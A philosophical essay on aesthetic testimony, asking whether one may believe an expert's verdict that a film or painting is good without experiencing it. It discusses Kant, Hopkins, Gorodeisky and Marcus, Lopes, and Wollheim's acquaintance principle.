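# Deferred and First-Hand Judgments of Value: Trusting an Expert's Verdict and Appreciating for Oneself

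## What it means to defer on a question of value

People judge many things to be good or bad, such as a film, a meal, a school, or a friend's decision to leave a job. Sometimes they judge from their own experience or after thinking the matter through, and sometimes they take the word of someone else, such as a reviewer or a friend with good taste. Philosophers call a claim passed from one person to another in this way testimony, and since about 2000 they have argued at length over whether it works for questions of value as it does for questions of fact. Most of that argument concerns art and beauty, though there is a parallel one about right and wrong.

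In a case from the philosopher Alison Hills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), the editor of the British film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells a woman named Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made. He gives no reasons, and Evelyn has not seen it. Hills thinks it would be odd for her simply to take his word and form a confident opinion that the film is excellent. Few philosophers deny that something is odd here, but they disagree about what it is and how much it matters.

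### Going to the film, believing the editor, valuing the film

Evelyn could respond to the editor's praise in at least three ways. She could go and see the film, believe without seeing it that it is great, or come to value it as people value a film they love and would hate to see lost. Only believing on the editor's word that the film is great is deference in the strict sense. Going to see it commits her to very little about its merit, and it is doubtful that anyone can start to value a film just because an editor praised it.

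The editor gives Evelyn a verdict, which is an overall judgment that something is good or bad, or better than something else, stated without the reasons for it. His verdict is also pure testimony, because he offers it for her to believe on his word alone. If he had described the camerawork or explained why the ending succeeds, she would have had more than his word to weigh. To defer is to accept a verdict on the speaker's word without checking the matter oneself. A first-hand judgment instead rests on one's own experience of the thing or one's own grasp of the reasons.

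A person can defer without being gullible. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evelyn may look into the editor's track record, or ask whether he has a social motive to lie, and still count as deferring so long as she does not try to verify the claim about the film. She can also take his remark seriously without deferring to it. She might suspend judgment, treat the remark as a prompt to see the film, and then decide for herself.

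Pure testimony is less common in ordinary life than one might expect. Critics describe a work and argue for their opinion of it, and friends compare a new film with ones the listener knows. An overall score on a review site such as Rotten Tomatoes comes closer to pure testimony. Philosophers concentrate on pure testimony because it isolates the speaker's word from everything else that might persuade the listener.

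People can follow a recommendation without deferring to it, so the fact that they follow recommendations all the time doesn't show that deference about value is normal. In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, Nguyen (2017) imagines a man named Tim who has heard a new jazz album a few times and disliked it. His friend Jane, a jazz musician whose taste he trusts, tells him that the album is incredible and that he is missing its brilliance. Tim buys a copy and listens again, seriously. That seems sensible, but most people would balk if he went around saying without qualification that the album was incredible. Tim has accepted that the album deserves more of his attention, which he can do while leaving open whether it is any good.

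It often takes little evidence to justify acting on a recommendation. A reader choosing between two unfamiliar novels can reasonably go by a friend's word, even if she thinks it is weak evidence, because she has nothing else to go on. But the philosopher Keren Gorodeisky points out that people sometimes spend a lot of time and money to see works that critics have praised, which is hard to explain unless they come close to knowing that the works have merit.

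Nguyen also describes a case in which the action does depend on a belief about value. A parent hears nothing worthwhile in rap, however many albums the child plays. A friend who is a professor of music theory says that rap is a complicated and musically valuable form, so the parent pays for the child to attend a rap academy. The parent wants the child to learn something worthwhile, not merely to be happy, so the decision makes sense only if the parent believes that rap is worthwhile. The parent took that belief from the professor and held it despite hearing nothing worthwhile in the music. Following advice therefore sometimes requires deference, though Evelyn's trip to the cinema does not, because she can go with an open mind and probably should.

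### What might pass from the editor to Evelyn

Suppose that Evelyn does believe the editor. Four different things might have passed between them: a true belief, knowledge, understanding and appreciation.

If *Citizen Kane* is great, she now has a true belief, and she would have it even if the editor had never watched the film and was repeating a fashionable opinion. A belief that is true by luck is not knowledge, so it also matters whether the editor is a reliable judge and whether she has good reason to trust him. Understanding means grasping the reasons the film is good, which would let her explain the verdict and judge similar films, but the verdict alone doesn't give her those reasons. Appreciation is roughly the experience of a thing's qualities as valuable, and she might learn every argument for the film by heart and still lack it because the film bores her.

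The difference between knowledge and understanding is familiar outside art. In *Moral Testimony*, Curtis gives the example of a student who knows a physics formula without seeing why it contains one constant rather than another. Curtis also reports Hills's view that another person's word can sometimes give us moral knowledge but cannot give us moral understanding.

Aaron Meskin, who defends reliance on testimony about art, accepts that testimony may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation. So it is no objection to his view that Evelyn was not moved by the film or cannot say what is good about it. Anyone who thinks she shouldn't believe the editor has to explain why a lack of understanding or appreciation should count against the belief itself, since many respectable beliefs come without either.

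### The mechanic and the painting

When a mechanic tells a driver that her car needs a new muffler, she believes it, and nobody thinks she ought to inspect the car herself first. Nguyen contrasts this with an art teacher's remark that Van Gogh's *Irises* is an extraordinarily beautiful painting. If someone who had never seen the painting came to believe it was very beautiful solely because the teacher said so, something would seem to have gone wrong. A more guarded belief would be easier to accept, such as that the painting is probably beautiful, or that the person is likely to find it so.

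The resistance to second-hand judgments seems to attach to verdicts of value in particular, so the contrast is not simply between cars and art. No one minds if a person learns from someone else that the painting contains spots of pure, unmixed purple, or that thick dark lines border the flowers. But he apparently cannot combine such reports into a judgment of the whole painting's quality, although a medical specialist does almost exactly this when she gives a considered opinion on symptoms described over the telephone.

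The difference between deferring on facts and deferring on value also shows up in speech. A person who has never been to Portugal can say that Lisbon is its capital. But if he says that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing without having seen it, he misleads his listeners in some way, and adding "but I haven't seen it" makes the remark sound even stranger.

Moral verdicts accepted on someone else's word provoke a similar reaction. Curtis observes that if someone believes it is raining because a colleague told her, we accept that as an answer, but if she believes that eating meat is wrong because a colleague told her, we expect her to give further reasons. The two cases may not have the same explanation, since answering a moral question rarely depends on having looked at or listened to anything. But the resemblance suggests that the oddness of Evelyn's position is not just a quirk of how people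 talk about films.

### Kant's hundred voices

The classic statement of the idea that beauty is different comes from §33 of Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant describes a man who does not find a building, view or poem beautiful. In his inmost conviction, the man will not let approval "be wrung from him by a hundred voices all lauding it to the skies". He may pretend to like the thing so as not to seem lacking in taste. He may even begin to doubt whether he has seen enough works of the kind. Kant compares him to someone who sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town, and starts to distrust his eyesight.

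Kant thinks that what many people have observed can be an adequate ground for believing a matter of fact, even for someone who believes he saw otherwise, but that what has pleased other people can never be a ground for judging a thing beautiful. Other people's disagreement can rightly make someone suspicious of his own judgment of beauty, but it cannot convince him that he is wrong.

Kant's man has seen the building and dislikes it, whereas Evelyn has not seen the film. In *Beauty and Testimony*, Hopkins (2000) finds nothing in the passage to suggest that Kant thought this difference mattered. Hopkins reads Kant as making the general claim that other people's considered opinions about beauty do not give a person decent grounds for her own.

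On that reading, the passage is hard to reconcile with another of Kant's views. He held that a person who calls a flower beautiful demands everyone's agreement, almost as if beauty were an objective property of the flower. Hopkins asks why, if the speaker is justified in demanding that others agree, they are not justified in agreeing when they hear him. More crudely, if there is something to know about a thing's beauty, it would be puzzling if one person could not learn it from another.

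Hopkins uses colour to challenge the explanation that judgments of beauty rest on pleasure and that hearing about a film gives Evelyn no pleasure in it. Judgments of colour also rest on a response, namely how the thing looks, yet a person who is told that a car is red may believe it without having had that response. Saying that beauty, unlike colour, apparently requires one's own response and not just somebody's only restates the puzzle.

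Another answer starts from Kant's view that the pleasure must be free from such things as national pride or self-congratulation at liking something difficult. Perhaps Evelyn can never be sure that the editor's pleasure was pure in this way. But people are not obviously much better at detecting vanity in their own pleasures, and a careful enough editor could tell her what he had found out about his. Hopkins still thinks Kant was largely right about testimony, and that this is a problem any theory of beauty, including Kant's, has to solve.

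### Pessimism and optimism

In this debate, pessimism about testimony is the view that deference on questions of value is illegitimate or defective in some special way, and optimism is the denial of that view.

The word "special" matters in this definition. Meskin believes that people who judge art are often unreliable, because snobbery makes them insincere and poor education makes them incompetent. He still counts as an optimist, since a bad mechanic is unreliable too and the remedy in both cases is to find someone better. A pessimist thinks that some further rule applies to judgments of value but not to judgments about car repairs. One proposed rule is Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects.

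Pessimists differ over what is wrong with believing the editor. Unavailability pessimists hold that Evelyn cannot get knowledge from him. Unusability pessimists allow that she may be able to, but say she ought not to form her belief in this way. Hardly any pessimists think the ban is absolute, and Wollheim himself allowed for exceptions "within very narrow limits".

An optimist can reply that Evelyn may have ordinary reasons to doubt a magazine editor. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the sense of oddness tends to persist even in cases where the speaker's credentials are stipulated. A better reply is that other cases prompt the opposite reaction. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, takes one from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, in which Miss Beevor believes that her pupil Cordelia is a musical genius. Fechter, who is better qualified to judge, tells Miss Beevor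 that people like her deserve punishment for encouraging students with no musical ear to attempt professional careers. Fileva argues that a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude that Cordelia is no genius, and could do so simply because Fechter says so. Unlike Evelyn, Miss Beevor has first-hand experience to set against the expert's word, and deferring still looks sensible.

One difference is that Miss Beevor's judgment matters a good deal for somebody else. Nguyen finds the same pattern in a pair of cases about a Turner painting. It is ridiculous for a wealthy man who cannot see the painting's beauty, and has given up trying, to hang it in his bedroom for life because art historians assure him that it is beautiful. But it seems quite reasonable for the director of a small museum, who cannot see its beauty either, to acquire it for the public on the same advice. If these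 reactions are sound, Evelyn's case is mainly evidence about people who are forming an opinion for their own enjoyment, and pessimists should be slow to generalise from it.

Prize juries, critics and advisers give verdicts that others act on without checking, and AI developers now pay experts to judge outputs that the developers do not judge themselves. Whether such arrangements are sound depends partly on what one person can gain from another's verdict.

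## Believing that something is good and appreciating it

Suppose Evelyn takes the editor's word that *Citizen Kane* is great, then sees it a week later and loves it. She would have agreed on both days that it is a great film. Philosophers of art disagree about what changed. One view is that she held the same belief throughout and now has better grounds for it. Another is that judging a film good means appreciating it, so she had only a belief about the film until she saw it and judged it for the first time in the cinema. On the second view, the editor could have given her that belief but not the judgment.

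### What a first-hand judgment consists in

If someone calls Hitchcock's *North by Northwest* excellent and a friend asks why, it would be baffling to answer that the critic Manohla Dargis thinks so, as Gorodeisky and Marcus (2018) point out in *Aesthetic Rationality*. Dargis's opinion may be very good evidence that the film is excellent, but the friend wanted to know what the speaker likes about it. If the speaker mentions the acting and the direction, he explains both how he came to like the film and why it deserves to be liked.

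Some kinds of liking are not appreciation. If someone enjoys a film because Cary Grant reminds him of a favourite schoolteacher, his enjoyment doesn't show that the film is good. Gorodeisky and Marcus say that a person who appreciates something becomes aware of its merit through the feeling itself. She takes the thing to deserve her liking, unlike someone who enjoys sleet in his eyes because it reminds him of happy days in Pittsburgh. She thinks her reasons hold for anyone who engages with it properly, whereas a football fan doesn't expect the other side to enjoy the result. She also likes it for its own sake, so a person who is delighted with a figurine because its head makes a perfect pipe cleaner is not appreciating it in this sense.

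Someone who appreciates a work for herself doesn't have to be able to put her reasons into words. In *Aesthetic Knowledge*, Gorodeisky and Marcus describe a viewer who is troubled by something in a film but can't say what. She reads several reviews and rejects their diagnoses, until one makes her think "That's it!" Only she could confirm that this was what had troubled her, so her reason must already have been present in her experience in some unformed way.

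Judging something's value first-hand typically involves encountering it, responding to it, and having at least a vague sense of which features prompted the response. Philosophers disagree about whether the response is the judgment itself or only a basis for it.

### Three accounts of aesthetic judgment

Jon Robson, who defends optimism about testimony, holds that aesthetic judgments are beliefs or something very like them. On his account, someone who judges that a film is great takes it to be true that it is great, and the pleasure of watching it can be a reason to think so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robson argues that optimism more or less follows from this, because people routinely get beliefs from one another. Cain Todd seems to accept that inference but takes it as a reason to deny that aesthetic judgments are beliefs. He holds that they are states of appreciation.

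Dominic McIver Lopes also separates judgment from belief, but without appealing to feeling. His example in *Aesthetic Acquaintance* (2009) is the Nakasendo, an old highway in Japan. A walker sees the road's beauty by seeing its twists and turns, and she couldn't see the beauty without seeing some such features. Her experience has what Lopes calls inseparable content, which a mental state has when it represents a thing as beautiful by, and only by, representing other features that seem to make the thing beautiful.

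The sentence "the Nakasendo is beautiful" has no inseparable content, since a listener can understand it with no idea what the road looks like. Adding "because it is twisty" doesn't change this, because the speaker still mentions the beauty and the twists separately. So on Lopes's account words cannot pass on an aesthetic judgment, though he thinks a photograph can. A friend who hears that the road is beautiful gets what he calls an aesthetic belief, which is enough for her to plan a trip around the road or advise others to go.

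Gorodeisky and Marcus agree that judgment and belief are different states, and think evaluative talk can express either. Someone who says the film *Timbuktu* is great normally expresses appreciation. But if she says it must be great because it is on her friend's list, she expresses a belief, and nobody minds that she hasn't seen it. Words such as "must" and "surely" usually mark such a belief. Unlike Lopes, they think the judgment itself is a feeling. Someone who saw the grace of a line in its curve but was unmoved would seem to be judging it graceful on Lopes's account but not on theirs.

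### Can one person pass a judgment of beauty to another?

If judging is appreciating, there is a short argument that no one can pass on a judgment of beauty by testimony:

1. To judge a thing beautiful is to appreciate it.
2. Appreciating a thing requires experiencing it.
3. Testimony does not give the listener an experience of the thing.
4. So testimony cannot give the listener a judgment that the thing is beautiful.

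Ordinary pessimists think that Evelyn does something wrong if she judges the film on the editor's word, but according to this argument she can't do so at all.

Almost everyone accepts that pure testimony does not provide an experience of the thing. But a critic who gives reasons may get a viewer to notice a feature of a film that she had missed, and to like the film partly because of it. Gorodeisky and Marcus count this as learning from criticism. The critic helps her towards the experience, but she still has to respond to the film herself.

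Appreciation also requires experience, almost by definition. It is debatable whether a photograph or recording is enough, but the editor's verdict alone plainly isn't.

The remaining claim is that to judge a thing beautiful is to appreciate it. Gorodeisky and Marcus defend it with the example of the lists that critics and their readers make of the year's ten best films. Suppose someone includes *Timbuktu* because of its Rotten Tomatoes score, without having seen it. A person compiling a joint list for a university department could fairly reject her list, as he could one made by throwing darts at a page of film listings. But he would have to count, however reluctantly, the list of a man who sincerely thinks the horror film *The Human Centipede* is the pinnacle of the art, because that man, unlike the other two, has made a judgment, even if a terrible one.

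They also describe a viewer who found *Timbuktu* boring but is sure that it is great because Dargis said so. If she leaves it off her list, nothing is wrong, and her belief may even lead her to watch it again with Dargis's praise in mind. If she puts it on the list out of deference to Dargis, her list should be excluded. She believes the same thing on the same grounds in both cases, so her believing Dargis can't be the problem.

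The example shows that people sometimes accept only a person's own response, but it is less clear that they always do. One might object that only the point of this particular game rules out borrowed opinions. Gorodeisky and Marcus reply that the game is a more regimented form of ordinary talk about art, and that people would be just as dismissive of someone who debated a film for an hour and then admitted that she hadn't seen it. That seems right about debates. But the museum director deciding whether to buy a Turner wants to know whether the painting is good, and for that purpose he or she would welcome a better judge's opinion.

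Gorodeisky and Marcus allow that Evelyn can justifiably believe on testimony that a thing is beautiful, so even if the argument works, it doesn't show that she was wrong to believe the editor. Hopkins objected that a solution of this kind concedes too much, because a belief about a film's beauty is "the next best thing" to a judgment of it, and a rule that lets her adopt the belief hardly restricts her. Gorodeisky and Marcus answer that a person can change her mind by changing what she believes or by changing what she appreciates, and that other people's verdicts can directly change only what she believes.

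This also helps explain why a hundred voices can make Kant's man doubtful but can't convert him. Gorodeisky and Marcus compare such a person with an airline passenger who screams in severe turbulence that everyone will die, although he knows that turbulence cannot bring the plane down. His knowledge gives him reason to distrust his fear but doesn't remove it. Similarly, the hundred voices may give Kant's man good reason to believe that the building is beautiful and that his dislike is mistaken, but he may still dislike it.

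### The numb critic, the unmoved listener and the fond reader

A wine critic might stop enjoying wine after thirty years in the trade, yet still detect faults and rank bottles as accurately as ever. If judgments are beliefs, she still judges wine, because she tastes it, notices what is good about it and forms a true belief. Lopes can probably say the same, provided that the critic perceives the wine's quality in its flavours. But if a positive judgment must be a feeling of liking, she no longer judges any wine to be good, which is hard to accept about someone who ranks wines so well.

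Gorodeisky and Marcus allow that a person may recognize what a feature contributes to a work's merit without taking pleasure in it, but they classify the result as a belief. That puts a critic who recognizes a wine's merits without enjoying it in the same category as someone who has only read her column. The critic has tasted the wine and can explain what is good about it, whereas her reader has only her verdict. The division between belief and appreciation leaves out this difference, which matters to anyone choosing whom to trust.

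Perhaps the wine critic is relying on her past enjoyment. Fileva discusses a person who loved Chopin and is now too depressed to enjoy his music, and another who has heard a piece so often that she will never enjoy it again. The depressed person may presumably still believe that the music is beautiful. If the other may too, then in Fileva's view they are both trusting their past selves, and one can ask why they may not trust other people as well. The wine critic is a harder case because she also ranks wines made since she stopped enjoying wine, and she has no past enjoyment of those to rely on.

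The wine critic doesn't seem to take pleasure in wine, even in Gorodeisky and Marcus's broad sense of "pleasure", which covers people who admire disturbing art. A viewer may say that she didn't enjoy Michael Haneke's *The Piano Teacher*, and yet be annoyed at having to wait until the next day to finish it and rush home from work to do so. Gorodeisky and Marcus count that as pleasure. The critic, however, goes on to the next glass only because it is her job.

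Their account better handles the case of a man who accepts from musical friends that a certain quartet is great, goes to hear it and feels nothing. His belief that the quartet is great gives him a reason to listen again, as Tim has with the jazz album. But he would mislead people if he announced without qualification that it was a great quartet, because he doesn't appreciate it. Gorodeisky and Marcus observe that "it is beautiful, but I do not like it" sounds peculiar in much the way that "it is raining, but I do not believe it" does. The man would more naturally say the quartet must be great but does nothing for him.

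A reader may love a novel that she believes is bad. If she loves it because she read it on her honeymoon, her love is like the pleasure of being reminded of a schoolteacher, and she can consistently think the book poor. But suppose she loves the prose and the characters, and her only reason for believing the book bad is that critics say so. Gorodeisky and Marcus would say that she judges the book good while believing it bad, and that she is at odds with herself in the way the frightened passenger is. This description seems fair, and it leaves open whether she or the critics are right.

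The case is harder for Gorodeisky and Marcus if she has reached the unfavourable opinion herself. Fileva imagines someone who judges for herself that Virginia Woolf's novels have more literary merit than Joseph Conrad's, but who enjoys only Conrad. This person thinks that a reader who responded more warmly to Woolf would have better taste than she does. Her judgment and her feelings differ even though she relies on no one's testimony. Gorodeisky and Marcus could call her opinion of Woolf a belief, but she worked it out from the books, which makes it quite unlike Evelyn's.

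The examples of the critic and the Woolf reader suggest that someone can judge a thing first-hand by understanding what is good about it, even without the feeling. The understanding and the feeling usually occur together, so it is easy to treat them as the same thing.

### Valuing a thing and believing it valuable

The same distinction applies outside art. Someone may be convinced that chess, gardening or a religious life is worthwhile and yet feel no attachment to it. On Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is disposed to feel various emotions about it, regards those emotions as appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons for acting in certain ways. Someone might accept the belief on another person's word, but that would not give them the emotional dispositions.

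One can object that valuing something doesn't always include believing that it is valuable. The reader who loves the bad novel seems to value it, and a small child treasures a blanket without any opinion about its worth. A defender of Scheffler could reply that the reader must at least think the book is valuable to her. This reply is less convincing for the child, who may be too young for such thoughts. Even if the objection is right, someone can still believe that a thing is valuable without valuing it.

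Gorodeisky and Marcus illustrate the practical difference with the death of a man named Morgan. Someone who has read the obituaries may know that he was special and that she has reasons to reflect on his life, but still not feel like doing it. Morgan's grieving friend does feel like it, so he visits Morgan's parents and keeps playing James Brown records. If anyone asks why, he need only mention his grief.

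They also make the more controversial claim that grief can itself be a way of knowing that Morgan mattered. People can grieve over things that don't warrant it, such as their favourite team's defeat, and critics will want to know how grievers can tell whether their grief is warranted. The point about motivation doesn't depend on that claim, but it shouldn't be exaggerated, since the parent who paid for the rap academy acted on a belief about value without enjoying the music.

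### Knowing that a response is merited

On the fitting-attitude account of value, to be valuable is to merit a certain response. To be admirable is to merit admiration, and to be beautiful is to merit appreciation. In aesthetics this view is often called sentimentalism. It is a view about what beauty is, and leaves open what state of mind someone is in when she judges a thing beautiful. Sentimentalists have generally assumed that this judgment is the belief that a certain feeling would be fitting. Gorodeisky and Marcus reject that assumption but take no position on whether sentimentalists are right about beauty.

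"Merit" has a restricted meaning here, because some good reasons for a response have nothing to do with merit. If someone offered a scholar a long list of new truths in return for believing something absurd, she would have a motive to believe it but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, if seeing a film cured baldness, that would be an excellent reason to see it, but it would not make the film any better. Only the features that make a film worth liking bear on its merit.

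On the fitting-attitude account, if the editor is right and Evelyn has good reason to trust him, she learns that *Citizen Kane* merits appreciation. She can know this without appreciating the film, just as a snake handler can know that a snake is dangerous without being afraid of it. Her belief is also connected to the feeling she lacks, because she believes that the feeling would be appropriate. That is why the unmoved listener can think that he is missing something and that the fault may lie with him.

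Daniel Whiting argues against this separation. In Fileva's summary, he claims that it would be irrational to acquire an aesthetic feeling on the basis of testimony, and that if so, it is also irrational to acquire the corresponding belief that way. Fileva replies that, by the same reasoning, no one could rationally believe on testimony that a person is admirable unless she could also rationally come to admire that person on testimony. Yet the belief, at least, seems unproblematic.

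Fileva's reply looks right, and the fitting-attitude account suggests why. The film merits appreciation because of its camerawork, its structure and other such qualities. The editor's word adds nothing to those qualities, so it gives Evelyn nothing to appreciate. But it can be good evidence that the film has them, and so can support the belief that the film is good.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

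Lopes thinks that much of the disagreement about testimony comes from confusing judgment with belief. He discusses the philosopher Alan Tormey's story of a man who says that one Italian fresco is better than those of Perugino and Pinturicchio, then admits that he has never seen it and is repeating a friend's opinion. His listener feels deceived. According to Lopes, the listener took the man to be engaged in criticism, which prepares other people to appreciate a work and should come from someone who has judged it. But people also discuss beauty to decide which recordings to buy or which places to visit, and for those purposes a belief from a reliable source is good enough.

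A pessimist might say that a traveller who plans a visit to the Nakasendo road on a friend's word believes only that she would judge it beautiful if she saw it, not that it is beautiful. Lopes compares her with someone betting on the colour of a ball hidden in an urn. If the bettor believes that he would find the ball black if he looked, he has grounds for believing that it is black, and the traveller likewise has grounds for believing that the road is beautiful.

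On this diagnosis, testimony can pass on aesthetic beliefs, as optimists say, but not aesthetic judgments, as pessimists say, so the two sides have largely been talking past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reconciliation. Both sides generally use "aesthetic judgment" to mean whatever state of mind our talk about art ordinarily expresses, and they disagree about what that state is. Gorodeisky and Marcus compare this dispute to the long argument in ethics over whether moral statements express beliefs or some other attitude, which no one could settle by giving "moral judgment" two meanings.

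Some pessimists, including Hopkins, also mean their view to apply to beliefs. Fileva draws an analogy with rain. In one sense, a person can make a perceptual judgment that it is raining only if she perceives the rain herself. But granting this would concede nothing to someone who claimed that nobody could learn about the rain from others.

Lopes is right that the distinction removes part of the disagreement, since optimists such as Meskin never claimed that testimony could supply appreciation. A real disagreement remains about what people usually express when they call a film great. Someone deciding whether to rely on an expert often doesn't need to settle it, because she needs to know whether she may believe the expert's verdict, not whether her belief would count as an aesthetic judgment.

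## Whether a judge must have experienced the thing judged

The best-known reason for thinking that Evelyn is not entitled to believe the editor is the acquaintance principle, which Richard Wollheim stated in *Art and Its Objects* (1980). He wrote that judgments of aesthetic value, unlike moral judgments, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that people can pass them on to each other only in rare cases. He offered little argument for the principle because he thought he was reporting what most philosophers of art already accepted.

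The principle rules out more than testimony. If every vase with certain proportions were elegant, someone who knew this rule and had the measurements of a vase in another city could infer that it was elegant, but the principle forbids her to form the belief that way. It also forbids inferring that Helen of Troy was beautiful from the passions she aroused. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, notices that someone could satisfy the principle by looking at the vase and still rely on the rule. He therefore strengthens the principle so that a person's aesthetic belief is legitimate only if she has experienced the object and grasps, on the basis of that experience, that the belief is true.

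### Two meanings of "must"

Hopkins points out that Wollheim's "must" has two possible readings. On the first, nobody can know that a film is great without having seen it. On the second, nobody should believe that the film is great without having seen it, even if someone else's word has put her in a position to know. The second reading requires experience in addition to the ordinary conditions for knowledge. Hopkins finds nothing in Wollheim or Kant that settles which reading they meant.

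In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Hopkins divides pessimists along the same line, into the unavailability and unusability camps. He thinks unusability is more promising, partly because of an argument from track records. Suppose Evelyn has watched hundreds of films that the editor praised and found nearly all of them good. She can reason by induction that the next film he praises is probably good too. If induction ever yields knowledge, it can do so here, provided the correlation is strong enough and the film really is good. A pessimist who still feels Evelyn shouldn't take the editor's word has to find a fault other than lack of knowledge.

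Hopkins also thinks that the obvious arguments for unavailability would count equally against first-hand judgment. If there are no truths about beauty, the editor has none to pass on and Evelyn has none to discover at the cinema. If critics disagree so widely that she can't tell which are reliable, she has just as much reason to doubt her own judgment.

To the objection that it is strange to tell someone to turn down knowledge, Hopkins replies that experts do this all the time. A historian may be sure that a colleague knows the answer to a disputed question and still not adopt the colleague's view until she has worked through the evidence, because settling such questions for herself is part of her job. The example offers some support, but the historian may believe her colleague and merely decline to rely on that belief in her own work.

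Hopkins needs to explain why people may nevertheless act on recommendations. He suggests that the rule doesn't apply when someone can neither settle the matter for herself nor remain agnostic. A person choosing among the films showing in town can't watch them all first, and she would be foolish to pick one at random, so she may believe a friend who tells her that one of them is good. Once she has seen it, the rule applies again. If the film leaves her undecided, Hopkins thinks she may not use her friend's opinion to settle the question. He counts this in favour of his view, because an optimist can't easily explain why the friend's opinion should no longer count.

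Hopkins may be wrong about the undecided viewer. Brian Laetz, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has pointed out that people tend to draw on others' opinions when their own first feelings about a work are mixed. If the viewer's friend knows far more about Iranian cinema than she does, it seems sensible for her to think, "I couldn't make up my mind, but he is sure it's good, so it probably is." Hopkins admits that he can't argue a determined optimist out of this reaction. He also leaves open what gives the rule its authority, and without an answer it is hard to see why Evelyn should give up a belief she has good evidence for.

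### From Sibley's claim to the need for experience

Anyone who thinks that knowledge of beauty requires experience has to explain why people can't learn about it from others as they learn about geography. The most promising explanation starts from Frank Sibley's argument that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its other features, but that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees an aesthetic one. A vase is graceful because of its curves, yet there is no rule that vases with such curves are graceful. People have to see the grace, which takes what Sibley called taste.

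If Sibley is right, Evelyn can't work out from a list of its features that *Citizen Kane* is great, but she may still be able to learn it from someone who has seen the film. Similarly, there is no rule for deriving a family resemblance from the measurements of two faces, yet people readily believe a friend who tells them that a baby looks like her grandmother.

So the argument needs another step, which the philosopher Malcolm Budd finds in the work of Michael Tanner:

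1. Each beautiful thing is beautiful in its own particular way, which no rule can specify.
2. To understand the claim that a thing is beautiful, a person has to grasp the particular way in which it is beautiful.
3. She can grasp this only by experiencing the thing.
4. She can't know something that she doesn't understand.
5. So she can't know that a thing is beautiful unless she has experienced it.

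Budd rejects the second premise. A person may need to have seen something green to understand the claim that a door is green, but she doesn't need to have seen the door's exact shade. Similarly, someone with a general grasp of beauty can understand that a thing is beautiful without knowing what its particular beauty is like. Budd accepts that a person must engage with a work directly to appreciate the particular way it is graceful, but he thinks she can know at second hand that it is graceful.

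Evelyn's case supports Budd. She understands the editor well enough to wonder whether he is right, and to be disappointed if she sees the film and finds it dull.

Budd's reply doesn't rule out a weaker requirement, since someone who had never experienced anything graceful might not understand the word. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli 2023) distinguishes two easily confused principles. Object-acquaintance requires a person to have experienced the object she judges, while property-acquaintance requires her to have experienced the aesthetic property she attributes to it. In either case, an adequate substitute for the object or property will do. Sauchelli defends property-acquaintance by comparison with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and so doesn't know what red looks like. Someone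 who has never experienced solemnity could learn that a piece of music is slow, restrained and mournful, and could repeat that it is solemn, but she wouldn't fully understand what she was saying.

Robson argued that a person can get some idea of the particular way a piece is beautiful just by learning that it is a requiem and not a lullaby. Sauchelli replies that this gives her very little idea of the piece's specific qualities, and that she gets even that much only because she has heard such music before.

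That seems right, but it restricts people much less than Wollheim's principle does. Evelyn has presumably seen great films before, so if that is all the experience she needs, she may believe the editor. But if she needs experience of the specific way *Citizen Kane* is great, Budd can reply as he did to Tanner.

### Photographs, lost paintings, proofs and a urinal

Taken literally, the acquaintance principle implies that someone who has seen the Taj Mahal only in photographs has no right to believe it is beautiful. Hardly anyone accepts this. Hopkins says that reproductions lose much of Cézanne's intensity but preserve Hopper's blandness perfectly. He denies that a picture is just another kind of testimony, because a picture of the Taj Mahal doesn't assert that the building is beautiful. The picture lets viewers see the building's other features and enjoy its beauty, and two people looking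 at the same picture can disagree about whether the building is beautiful.

Defenders of the principle therefore usually allow for what Paisley Livingston calls aesthetic surrogates, things that present enough of the original's relevant aesthetic features. Sauchelli thinks a good translation of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice* can be a surrogate for the German text, at least for the work's more general qualities. Hopkins goes further and allows people to judge what they have only imagined, since they often decide which clothes to wear together, or how to decorate a room, by picturing the result.

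In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay (2025) doubts that deliberate imagining can replace first-hand experience, because a person finds in it only what she put there. He prefers mental imagery, which often arises unbidden and can surprise her. His examples include an unframed black square by Malevich, 105 centimetres on each side, which a listener can picture from the description, and portobello mushroom ice cream, which she can more or less taste on hearing its name. But a surprising image can still be wrong. If the thought of the ice cream disgusts her, she needs further reason to think it really tastes that way, and a friend who has eaten it would probably be a better guide.

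None of these concessions helps Evelyn, who has only a verdict and nothing to look at or picture. Lost works are a harder case for pessimists. Nobody can see a painting that was destroyed in antiquity, yet it seems reasonable to believe the people who saw it and praised it. Hopkins suggests that his rule lapses for lost works as it does for someone choosing a film. But the rule was supposed to lapse only when a person can't remain agnostic, and an art historian can easily remain agnostic about a lost painting.

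Simon Blackburn suggests instead that people who seem to be judging a thing's beauty are sometimes only reporting its reputation. That is plausible when someone says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world, since the speaker can't have compared her with millions of forgotten people. It is less plausible for natural beauty. If a hiker comes back from a valley and tells a friend that it is beautiful, the friend will probably believe that it is beautiful, not just that hikers admire it. The friend could also visit the valley, so a pessimist can't excuse the belief by saying that first-hand experience is impossible.

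A student who can't follow a mathematical proof may likewise believe her professor that it is beautiful. Some philosophers suspect that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful only mean that it is simple, or something similar, in which case her belief isn't aesthetic, but others dispute this. Proofs also make it harder to say what "experience" means in the acquaintance principle. It can't mean sense perception for proofs, or for literature, since a poet could compose a poem in her head and enjoy it later from memory. If experiencing a proof means following its steps, the principle comes close to requiring that the judge of a proof understand why the verdict is true.

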